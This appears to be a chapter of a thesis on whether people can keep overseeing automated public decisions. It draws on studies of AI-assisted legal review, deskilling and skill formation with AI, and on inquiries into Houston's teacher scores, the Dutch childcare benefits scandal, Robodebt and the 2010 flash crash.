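The closest thing to an experiment on the benefits office is a study of Los Angeles debt cases in which the person sued never responded. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports that court lawyers have about four minutes to check each case against more than a dozen requirements. The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had ruled for the debt collector and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment and 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount.

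In the trial, 66 law students received 80 minutes of training and then worked on 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. One randomly chosen group worked unaided. The other saw recommendations from a system that used the language model GPT-4.1, each supported by quotations and tables from the file. Averaged across requirements, the assisted students were 5.3 percentage points more accurate, and they took 26% less time. Their confidence rose only slightly, and the increase could be due to chance.

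Much of the gain came from fewer false alarms. Among 11 reviews of cases with a defect serious enough to block the judgment, the assisted students rejected nine and the unaided students eight. The system helped more with excessive claims, where assisted students caught 17 of 18 and unaided students caught 11. Average accuracy doesn't show this difference, which matters because a false alarm takes some of the court's time, while a missed defect can cost a debtor part of her wages.

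The assisted students caught most of the system's mistakes, but they also accepted a few that unaided students avoided. On six of the seven requirements, assisted students were one to three points more accurate than the system alone, which could again be chance. The students were new to this work, had more than twice the time that court staff have, and followed a checklist. Staff with four minutes might check less carefully. No group saw the recommendations without the quotations, so the trial can't show how much the quotations contributed.

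Whether a reviewer improves decisions also depends on how often she overrules the model when it is right. Suppose the model is wrong in a share a of cases. The reviewer corrects a share d of those errors and wrongly overturns a share f of the correct decisions. The final error rate is then

a(1 − d) + (1 − a)f

Suppose a model is wrong on 8% of claims, and a caseworker who reviews its decisions corrects 60% of its errors but overturns 2% of its correct decisions. Her review lowers the error rate from 8% to 5.0%. If the agency switches to a model that is wrong on only 2% of claims, and her rates stay the same, her review raises the error rate from 2% to 2.8%. A manager who sees those figures has a good reason to stop having her review decisions, even though she may be one of the few people left who can assess a claim unaided.

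### When an explanation helps

An explanation might help a caseworker find the model's mistakes, or it might only persuade her that there are none. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues asked online participants to judge the tone of reviews and answer questions from a law school admission test. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, and accuracy was no better than when the AI showed only its confidence. Explanations had no effect on trust among the Dutch police officers. Online participants have less at stake than officials, but fluent text could mislead both. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) argues that language models' fluent explanations make their advice seem more credible.

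*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, reports five experiments in which a total of 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. When a maze was hard, an explanation that highlighted the AI's route let people check it faster than they could find their own, and they accepted fewer wrong answers. When a maze was easy, the highlighting made little difference. Many official decisions, unlike mazes, have no right answer that anyone can see.

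A quotation from a claimant's file works rather like the highlighted route, because the caseworker can open the payslip and compare the figures. If the explanation is only that the claimant's history "suggests weak attachment to work", she has nothing to compare. In the Los Angeles trial, accuracy improved most on requirements that otherwise required searching many pages for one fact. Worledge and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment with 206 law students, in which AI highlighting of legal complaints cut the time needed by 30% with no measured loss of quality. AI summaries improved neither speed nor quality.

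Quotations are less useful when the model has overlooked something. A caseworker could confirm every quotation in the cannery worker's refusal, but she would have to look at the file herself to notice the payslips the model missed.

Asking an official to decide before she sees the model's decision can make her examine the case herself. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this approach in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), with 199 people who chose ingredients to replace in a meal. They compared showing the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately with making people decide first, wait, or click to see the suggestion. The three slower designs reduced acceptance of wrong suggestions, but people liked the most effective ones least. An agency with a backlog might dislike them too, since they use up much of the time that the model saves. A single session of choosing ingredients is also weak evidence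 of whether officials would keep thinking for themselves after a year of such prompts.

### Do experts lose the skill?

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how experienced doctors performed without AI after their clinics began using it. At the end of 2021, four Polish clinics introduced an AI system for spotting polyps, which are growths in the bowel, and used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 examinations and had nearly 28 years of experience on average. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95%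 confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Other things changed in the same months: Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and patients from the waiting lists may have had fewer adenomas. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. Much of the drop also came from the five female doctors, whose rate fell by 15 points, while the 3-point drop among the 14 men could easily be chance.

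With AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided before the system arrived, though this difference could be chance too. A change in patients or workload would explain why rates after the system arrived were low both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided skill had already declined.

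A Norwegian trial found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Yuichi Mori had also worked on the Polish study. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

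| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change between the first and last phases in either group. However, three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest loss or gain. Doctors estimated polyp size by eye, and this measure is less well established than the adenoma rate.

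The two studies also differed in that the Polish doctors still used AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade once doctors stop using AI. If so, the Polish result is the better guide to what happens on the day a benefits model crashes, and the Norwegian result is the better guide to what happens some months after an agency withdraws it.

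Two further studies are more encouraging. In a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which Pedersen and colleagues discuss, unaided detection did not decline after AI arrived, and the doctors with high detection rates learned faster. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this a reassuring signal, though three years of extra practice could hide a loss. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI got better results when they later worked independently than doctors who had trained conventionally. The study used past records and covered only six doctors, so the groups may have differed from the start.

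*Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in just one study, the Polish one. Experts may lose skill within months, but the evidence is too limited and mixed to establish this.

### Do beginners acquire it at all?

Caseworkers who start after the model is in use may never learn to assess a claim. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* distinguishes this from deskilling, in which people lose a skill they already had.

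Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete two tasks with a software library that was new to them. Half, chosen at random, could use an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The assisted programmers scored 17 percentage points lower, or about 0.74 standard deviations, and had not finished the tasks significantly faster. The gap was widest in debugging, the skill people need to find mistakes in AI's work. Shen and Tamkin think the unaided group learned more because they ran into errors and had to resolve them.

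They also watched every screen recording and identified six ways of using the assistant.

| How the programmers used the assistant | Average time (minutes) | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Let it write all the code | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then let it take over | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 24 | 68% |
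| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 24 | 86% |

Programmers who fully delegated saved a few minutes but learned less. However, the programmers chose their own approach, so the more curious or able ones may have asked more questions and would have scored well anyway. Each row also covers only a few people. The quiz came minutes after the tasks, so it didn't measure what anyone remembered a month later. Assistants have improved greatly since GPT-4o, which probably makes full delegation faster and more tempting.

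*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025) reports a field experiment in which Hamsa Bastani and colleagues randomly varied the help that nearly a thousand high-school mathematics students in Turkey received during practice. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than students without one, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without AI. A tutoring version that gave hints instead of answers improved practice results by 127% and largely removed the drop in exam results, but didn't raise them above those of students who had practiced without AI. The experiment lasted only a few sessions, and students who want to finish an exercise may behave differently from staff who are accountable for their decisions.

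AI can also improve learning. In *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning* (2025), Gregory Kestin and colleagues compared a purpose-built AI tutor with a well-taught physics class. The 194 university students learned about twice as much from the tutor, in less time, although the study covered only two lessons and tested students straight afterwards. The tutor's designers wanted students to do the reasoning, so they had it give help one step at a time. An agency that buys a model to process claims has no such reason to withhold the answer.

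Easy access to AI help may make people worse at working without it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI help on request, then alone again. They asked for help more often when it was cheaper, and those who asked did worse in the final round. People who ask for help may differ from those who don't, so asking may not have caused the whole gap. Access is even easier for a caseworker who finds a model's answer already on every file.

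### What would connect these results to an agency

Most of these people used AI for between an hour and several months, but the thesis is about organisations over many years. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno write that there is almost no systematic research on how repeated delegation to language models affects independent judgement. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains part of the difficulty. Experiments can test what people can do without AI, but only for small groups. Companies' usage records cover far more people but don't show what any of them has learned.

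Work done with AI doesn't show whether someone has gained the skill, since two programmers may produce the same work with AI although only one has learned to do it alone. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025 and linked them to the entrants of supervised contests that ban AI. Yao's findings suggest that these contests admit people who use AI alongside practice and exclude those who use it as a replacement. The records can't prove this because people chose how to use AI, but they do support testing staff without AI.

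Even perfect information about individuals would not show whether an agency could manage without AI. Suppose an agency receives 1,200 claims a day, and 100 caseworkers decide 12 each. Ten years after it adopts an AI model, 30 caseworkers remain, all as quick and accurate as before. Individual tests would detect no deskilling, yet without the model the agency could decide only 360 claims a day. Conversely, average results can be poor even though a small team could still teach the others. The formal models of knowledge collapse assume a link between individual effort and shared knowledge, which none of these experiments measured.

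Agencies could measure how well their staff work without AI. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter responding to the Polish study, propose that hospitals audit performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular practice with it switched off. A benefits agency could do the same by drawing a random sample of new claims each year for staff to decide without the model, and having an independent panel determine the right answers. The agency would need about 490 claims in each round to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 84%. It should also record how long the claims take, and report results for recent recruits separately, because older colleagues' skill could otherwise hide that new staff had never learned the job.

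A government that introduces a model in one office after another could choose the order at random. Researchers could then compare how skills change in offices with the model and in those still waiting for it, a comparison that the Polish study lacked. Managers could test whether reviewers notice mistakes by slipping invented files with known errors into the approval queue, much as airports insert images of fictitious weapons into baggage scans. This would test reviewers under their normal workload, which matters because laws that require human oversight rely on them to notice errors.

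Sampling claims still wouldn't test whether a whole office could take the work back, including supervising it, keeping records and training extra staff. To test that, the agency would have to switch the model off in one district for a few weeks, with reserve staff ready to prevent late payments. If the district fell behind, managers could start training more caseworkers while they still had experienced people to teach them.

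## Inquiries and court cases on automated public decisions

Lawsuits and official inquiries can show what happens when a public body runs a faulty system for years and the people it harms try to stop it. Experiments on reviewers and trainees can't show this, whereas judges and commissioners have the power to demand records. Three well-documented cases concern a Texas school district that scored its teachers, the Dutch tax authorities' fraud checks on parents, and an Australian welfare department that calculated debts by averaging. None of these bodies used a large neural network, and the cases became famous because something went badly wrong, so they are a poor guide to how often automated decisions fail. But they can help show whether people lost control because a system was too complex to follow, because someone kept it secret, or because officials ignored what they knew.

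### Houston's teacher scores

In the 2011–12 school year, the Houston Independent School District began rating teachers partly by how much their students' test results improved. It bought the ratings from a software company, SAS. The company's statistical model compared the average growth in test scores among a teacher's students with the statewide average for the same grade or course. In simplified form, the system then calculated

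index = (students' growth − average growth in the state) / standard error

The standard error measures how uncertain the estimate is. An index of 2 or more put a teacher in the highest of five categories, and an index below −2 put her in the lowest. Suppose a teacher's students improved by 3 points less than the average. With a standard error of 1.4, her index is −3 / 1.4 = −2.14, which puts her in the lowest category. With a standard error of 1.6, it is −1.88, which puts her one category higher, although her students did no better.

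From 2012 to 2014 the ratings counted for half of a teacher's appraisal. The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, and it judged principals by whether the district met that goal. The district fell far short of the goal, but the share of these teachers who left rose from about 20% to 25% over three years.

SAS treated the software that produced the scores as a trade secret and refused to show it to the teachers or the district, as the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas explained in its *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017). The district admitted that it never checked the scores or paid anyone else to do so. It also conceded that a teacher who tried to recalculate her own score would fail. Even the teachers' expert witness, who had much more access to the code than any teacher, couldn't reproduce the scores.

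Texas law let a teacher facing dismissal bring a representative, hear the evidence, question witnesses and present her own case, but these rights were of little use against a number that nobody at the hearing could check. Freiesleben and colleagues showed that people can contest a decision by correcting the facts behind it, without inspecting the model, but Houston's teachers couldn't do that either. The district gave each of them a list of her students and the share of teaching it credited to her, but not all the test scores used in the calculation, which included those of students elsewhere in the state.

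The Houston district was also unwilling to promptly correct errors it found. It told teachers that changing one person's information would mean paying SAS to repeat the analysis for the whole district, which could change everyone else's results. Because each score depended on all the others, a teacher who wanted to be sure of her own would have needed the data behind every score. By contrast, a caseworker who finds three missing weeks in the cannery worker's file can fix that file alone.

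The teachers' union and several teachers sued in 2014, arguing among other things that the district had denied them due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure before the government takes away something like a job. The court relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests. An appeals court had ruled that their hearings were unfair because the laboratory samples no longer existed and the controllers couldn't have them retested. The Houston court thought the teachers had a stronger case, because drug tests are routine, while experts still disagreed about scores of this kind. In May 2017 it allowed the due process claim to go to trial.

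The court reasoned that when a public body makes important decisions with secret algorithms that deny people due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the algorithms secret. It therefore did not propose to make SAS publish its software. The same reasoning could apply to a neural network that nobody can explain, because the teachers only had to show that they had no meaningful way to find out whether their scores were wrong, without proving that they were.

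But the right that the court recognised was fairly narrow. The court counted a score as accurate if SAS had calculated it correctly by its own method from the right data. The teachers lost on the separate question of whether the method measured good teaching. One of their own experts agreed that the scores were correlated with a teacher's effect on test results, and the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". The court also rejected their claims that the system was too vague and treated teachers unequally. The sophisticated formula failed because it was secret, so a crude one that everyone could check might have survived the lawsuit.

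American School & University reported in *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017) that the district settled before trial that October and paid $237,000 in legal fees. According to the AFT, a national teachers' union, the district agreed to restrict its use of such scores. The district had ended its contract with SAS the year before.

Secrecy was mostly to blame in Houston. Complexity made matters worse, because even full disclosure would have helped an expert far more than a teacher working alone. The district's officials were also at fault for pushing teachers out of their jobs based on scores they had never audited. Outsiders learned this mainly because the lawsuit forced the district to answer written questions, including whether it verified the scores.

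### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch case is harder to blame on a single cause. The Netherlands pays parents part of their childcare costs in advance and works out the exact amount afterwards, so some parents have to pay money back. In 2013 the tax authorities, who run the scheme, introduced a risk classification model to pick out applications that were likely to contain errors. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the model with the help of two official investigations, one by the Dutch Data Protection Authority and one by a parliamentary committee. It worked roughly as follows:

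1. The authorities developed the model by comparing past applications that staff had classified as correct or incorrect.
2. The model checked each new application against several dozen risk factors and gave it points for each one that applied, with more points for factors that carried more weight.
3. The total was the application's risk score.
4. The system approved low-scoring applications automatically and sent the highest-scoring ones to a civil servant.

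The model used Dutch citizenship as one factor and gave higher scores to applicants who were not citizens. It also included a self-learning algorithm, which could change how it worked without a programmer changing it.

The civil servants who reviewed these applications weren't told why the model had flagged each one. A reviewer knew that a family's score was high, but not whether an odd invoice or the parents' citizenship had raised it. She could still examine the application, but she couldn't judge whether the suspicion was reasonable, which is risky for anyone prone to automation bias. The authorities suspended benefits as soon as the model selected someone, so the family's payments had already stopped. The reviewer could then label the parents as fraudsters for any error, however small.

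A model trained on an office's past checks can also make the office's suspicions look like facts. Suppose two groups each submit 1,000 applications, and 100 in each group contain an error. Officials distrust the first group and check half of its applications, but only a tenth of the second group's. They find about 50 errors in the first group and 10 in the second. If the office treats every unchecked application as correct, its records show error rates of 5% and 1%, and a model trained on them will rate the first group as five times riskier. Something like this is plausible in the Netherlands, because officials did single out nationalities. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants.

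Parents who tried to contest a decision often didn't know what they were contesting. Officials asked them for more evidence of their entitlement, but often didn't reply when parents asked which information was wrong or missing. The parents therefore knew less than the cannery worker, who knows that her agency has counted 24 weeks. Journalists, politicians and oversight bodies could not get meaningful information about the model either.

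Much of the harm came from rules that were easy to understand and had nothing to do with the model. A missing signature on a childcare contract could lead the authorities to reclaim everything they had paid. Poorer parents then owed more, because the state had covered up to 96% of their costs, compared with a third for wealthy parents. On a childcare bill of €12,000, a poor family could owe up to €11,520 and a rich one about €4,000. If parents labelled as fraudsters had to repay more than €3,000, the authorities automatically assumed that they had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, and refused to let them pay in instalments. The authorities were also under pressure to recover enough money to cover the cost of their fraud detection, which gave them a reason to pursue even weak accusations.

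Amnesty International says the model was a small part of the scandal and does not attribute all the harm to it. The Dutch government disputed one of Amnesty's main findings, arguing that asking whether someone is a Dutch citizen is different from using nationality as a risk factor. Amnesty replied that the question still separates people by nationality, even if it treats all foreigners alike. Amnesty seems right, since the applicant's score depended on the answer.

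Amnesty calls the model a black box, a term that covers two different problems here. The Data Protection Authority established that the model awarded points and that citizenship was one of its factors. To that extent the opacity was what Müller calls shallow, because the institution could have found the reasons but didn't give them to its caseworkers or to parents. Explaining how the self-learning part reached one family's score might have been harder. Disclosure would probably have exposed the use of citizenship years earlier, but it would not have changed the rules on missing signatures or repayment. Official conduct therefore seems a more important cause than complexity.

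Warnings came well before the scandal became public in 2018. Four advisory bodies warned in 2016 and 2017 that the design of the benefits system could quickly get people into serious financial trouble, and the National Ombudsman reported in 2017 that 232 families had been treated disproportionately harshly. Lawyers, whistleblowers and journalists also gave warnings. In December 2020 the parliamentary committee concluded that the injustice was unprecedented, and the cabinet fell the following month. The argument over profiling has continued. In May 2026 the NL Times (2026) reported that a commission had urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination.

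### How Robodebt turned wages into debts

Australia's Robodebt scheme used arithmetic that anyone could do on a pocket calculator. Between 2015 and 2019, the Department of Human Services compared the earnings that benefit recipients had reported each fortnight with the annual earnings that their employers had reported to the tax office. If the figures didn't match and the recipient could not explain why, the department spread the employer's figure evenly over the period of employment, which was often the entire year. For a full year, it assumed that

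income in each fortnight = annual income / 26

If this average was too high for the benefit the person had received in a fortnight, the department demanded money back. But Australian law bases benefits on what a person actually earns each fortnight, so that people get help when they have little or no income.

Deanna Amato, whose court case helped to end the scheme, worked full-time for the first half of a financial year, then stopped to study and claimed a student benefit only in the second half. Someone in her position who earned A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December would have earned A$26,000 over 13 fortnights. Dividing that by 26 gives A$1,000 for every fortnight of the year.

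| | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
| Receives a benefit | No | Yes |
| True income per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Income she reports to the department | None required | A$0 |
| Income the department assumes | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |

Every report she made was true, but the department would conclude that she had failed to declare A$13,000. Under a hypothetical benefit of A$500 a fortnight that falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, the department would say she had been overpaid A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,850 altogether. The 10% penalty it added to debts would bring the demand to A$6,435, although she owed nothing.

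Averaging can also understate a real overpayment. Under the same invented rules, a person who receives the benefit all year and earns A$300 a fortnight for half the year should lose A$1,300 in benefits, but averaging puts the loss at A$650. The method was reliable only for people whose earnings hardly varied. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* reports an analysis of government data covering 2010 to 2019. Among people with earnings, fewer than 3% of those on youth payments and about 5% of those on the main unemployment benefit had a stable income over the year.

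### Why such a simple error was so hard to contest

The government later set up the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry that could compel people to give evidence. In an overview reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), its head, Catherine Holmes, explains why recipients found the debts so hard to challenge. The debt notices didn't explain how the department had calculated the amount. The first letters asked people to confirm their earnings for the year, and many did so correctly, without being warned that the department would then average the figure. Staff left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. Recipients needed payslips from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep them for six months.

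Only about 40% of people in the 2015 pilots contacted the department, partly because it used old addresses. Officials could therefore expect the system to use averaging for most people. By late January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76% of those in the online scheme.

Automation made the problem much larger. The department had compared its records with tax data for years, but staff had treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate. They reviewed about 20,000 files a year, spoke to the recipients and, if necessary, asked employers for details. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 notices a week, about 50 times as many. An officer who phoned Amato would have quickly learned that she had worked for only half the year.

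The government's own lawyers had identified the flaw before the scheme began. Holmes traces what officials knew and when:

- **Late 2014.** Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law.
- **February 2015.** Officials informed ministers that the plan would need new legislation.
- **March 2015.** Officials drafted a proposal for cabinet that didn't mention averaging and stated that no legislation was necessary.
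- **August 2018.** The law firm Clayton Utz concluded in a draft opinion that the department could not work out benefits in this way. Officials left the opinion in draft and did not act on it.
- **September 2019.** The Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that averaged income could not prove a debt without evidence that the person had earned a steady income.
- **November 2019.** The government stopped raising debts solely by averaging.

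Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, cancelled some recipients' debts because an average did not prove what someone had earned. The department carried out the tribunal's orders in those cases but kept averaging everyone else's income. It should have either appealed or changed its practice. The rulings were easier to ignore because the tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so other recipients couldn't cite them.

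When a woman named Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, government lawyers advised that income averaging could not support it. Instead of defending averaging before a judge, the department used other evidence to recalculate the debt to zero, hoping to end the case without a general ruling. In Amato's case later that year, the court declared that averaged income was not enough to establish a debt.

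The Commonwealth Ombudsman didn't stop the scheme either. He investigated in early 2017, after newspapers had reported for weeks on debts that were plainly wrong. Officials gave him a new legal opinion in favour of averaging. When he pressed them, they also handed over the 2014 advice, but claimed the scheme had since changed to meet the lawyers' concerns. Holmes found this was untrue. The Ombudsman reported that the scheme's rules accurately reflected the law, and ministers used his report to answer their critics for the next two years.

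In March 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) made findings about six people whom Holmes had referred to the commission. It found that Mark Withnell, a manager at the Department of Human Services, had intentionally misled officials at the Department of Social Services in 2015 while they were preparing the cabinet proposal. It also found that Serena Wilson, a senior official at the Department of Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It classed both acts as serious corrupt conduct. It cleared the other four people of corrupt conduct, including Scott Morrison, who was minister for social services in 2015 and later prime minister.

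### What Robodebt means for the case against opaque models

Robodebt is evidence against the view that people lose control of institutions mainly because AI is hard to understand. Its calculation, a division by 26, could be explained without interpretability research. Recipients couldn't follow the reasons for their debts because the department didn't give them any, and tribunal rulings had little effect because officials disregarded them. An agency could withhold reasons and disregard rulings even if its model were easy to understand. If the decisions of an agency that uses AI become impossible to contest, investigators should check for unexplained notices and ignored rulings before they blame the model.

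Income apportionment, a separate practice from averaging, was another simple rule that went wrong. The Parliament of Australia's *Miscalculation* describes how officials spread a person's earnings over the days of two or more benefit fortnights when it was unclear exactly when the person had earned them. They did this in situations where the law didn't allow it. Even a rule that is easy to read can remain in unlawful use until someone with the power to stop it compares it with the law.

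Even so, averaging was simple enough for outsiders to check once they knew about it. Journalists and welfare groups could demonstrate errors using only payslips and arithmetic. Terry Carney, a law professor and former tribunal member, could criticise the method in a legal article without access to the department's software. And because one rule had produced the debts, the government could find them and cancel them together. Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, puts the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of this from 381,000 people and agreed to refund it.

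The Dutch government found it harder to undo the harm. In 2021 it still didn't know exactly how many parents it had harmed, although 42,000 had come forward. It offered victims a fixed sum of €30,000, or more if they could show larger losses, but the programme soon ran into delays. The two cases differ in many ways, so the risk model can't fully explain the contrast. But Dutch families were harmed by a combination of risk scores, individual reviewers' judgements and harsh recovery rules, and the government couldn't undo that harm by reversing one calculation.

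A neural network could make repair even harder. If the Australian department had used one to estimate each person's debt from several hundred details, Amato could have proved her own estimate wrong with her payslips, but that would have revealed little about whether other people's estimates were wrong. A court would have had no single step to declare unlawful. Recipients would have needed an argument like the Houston teachers', that a government may not take something from people on the basis of a figure they can't check. That argument might even work faster than the one that ended Robodebt because nobody would have to find the error, but judges would have to be willing to strike down a system that may be accurate.

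An opaque model would also give dishonest officials a better excuse. The officials who misled the Ombudsman had to give a false account of a method that he could in principle have checked. With a neural network, they could have truthfully said that nobody knew exactly how it reached its figures, and given him its average accuracy instead.

### What investigators used to reconstruct events

What an inquiry can establish depends heavily on its access to records. In June 2021, a Federal Court of Australia judge approved a first settlement, worth A$112 million, between the government and Robodebt's victims. In his summary of *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), he called the scheme a massive failure of public administration. But he saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had actually known it was unlawful, and he thought a blunder was usually more likely than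 a conspiracy. The case had settled before trial, so no one had questioned the officials in court. Two years later, Holmes reported dishonesty and collusion to hide the legal problem.

Holmes had far more material to work with. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme obtained over 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses over 303 hours. The witnesses' evidence was not enough on its own, and the commission explained in introducing its report that it quoted emails and briefs at length because there was so little direct evidence of what had happened. The ministers' briefing in February 2015 stated that the plan needed new legislation, but the cabinet proposal in March stated that it did not. The change led investigators to ask who had written the proposal and what they knew.

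Investigators in all three cases relied on traces that people leave when they work together. Some of these traces would still exist if AI systems took over the work, but others might not.

| What investigators used | What they learned | What might remain if AI did the work |
|---|---|---|
| Australian briefings and cabinet drafts | Officials dropped a legal warning | Prompts and drafts, if the agency saved them |
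| A Dutch spreadsheet of applicants' nationalities | Staff looked for fraud by nationality | Unequal scores, which testers could measure |
| Dutch officials' remarks about an "Antillean nest" | Staff were prejudiced against Caribbean families | Probably no remarks at all |
| Houston's written answers in the lawsuit | The district never checked its scores | The same answers, since people would still have to give them |

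Automated records would be better in some ways than those officials keep. A log can contain every input and output, while officials forget things, hold meetings without minutes and leave inconvenient opinions in draft. Investigators can change the citizenship in a file and rerun the model to test whether the result changes. If an agency keeps the model and its logs, an inquiry might prove discrimination more quickly than the Dutch authorities' critics did.

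But the agency may not have the records. When the Houston teachers asked for the data and software behind their scores, the district answered that they were SAS's trade secrets and that it did not have them. It rejected requests under the state's public information law for the same reason. An agency that rents a language model could be in the same position, with the logs on a supplier's computers and the old version of the model no longer available.

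Records of what a system did are also less useful for showing what anyone intended than documents people wrote themselves. Even with such documents, the National Anti-Corruption Commission had to question more than 40 witnesses, including all six people Holmes had referred, to decide whether those six had meant to mislead others. It still found too little admissible evidence to prove a crime by Withnell or Wilson, partly because the law barred prosecutors from using key admissions from the Commission's investigation.

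What officials knew also affected how much the victims received. In June 2026, Beach set aside the 2021 settlement with both sides' agreement, after the Royal Commission had uncovered new evidence. He allowed the victims to add a claim for misfeasance in public office, a civil wrong that requires proof that officials knew they were acting unlawfully or were recklessly indifferent to it. The earlier claim for refunds had required proof only that the government had taken money without a legal basis. The new settlement, announced in the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) as worth A$548.5 million, included A$475 million for compensation.

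If an AI system had written the 2015 cabinet proposal without the lawyers' warning, and the officials given the draft had never read the original advice, recipients could still have recovered the money they had paid. But to win a claim for misfeasance, they would have had to prove that somebody was reckless in leaving the drafting to the system, which is much harder than proving that somebody lied in an email.

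## Automated markets and the time it takes to explain a crash

Financial markets have let automated systems act on one another for longer than almost any other institution, so they are a good test of whether people can explain what such systems do together. Investigators of an electronic market have a record of every order to the millisecond, but often no person decided on a particular trade, whereas the Robodebt investigators had emails and witnesses and had to work out what officials knew. Most trading programs in 2010 followed fixed rules that people had written, so machine learning was not what made their combined behaviour hard to explain.

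### Thirty-six minutes on 6 May 2010

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour, and no economic news explained the fall. Mary Schapiro, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), testified five days later that the Dow Jones index of large companies was already down 3.9% by 2:42 p.m. In the next five minutes it lost another 573 points, which left it 9.2% below the previous day's close.

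The trouble began in E-mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. They trade on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, and each was worth about $50,000. The staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, reconstructed the events in a joint report that Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote at length in *The Flash Crash: High-Frequency Trading in an Electronic Market*:

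1. At 2:32 a mutual fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, began selling 75,000 contracts worth $4.1 billion to protect its shareholdings against a fall. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.
2. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds, bought many of the contracts, as did other intermediaries and longer-term investors. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets, bought futures and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.
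3. By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Offers to buy had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day.
4. At 2:45:28 the exchange's software stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose.
5. Many individual shares kept falling because few people were bidding for them. Over 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. By 3:08 the futures and most shares were back near their earlier prices.

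During the Flash Crash, shares in the consultancy Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, then recovered to $39.51 by 2:50 (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016, *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*).

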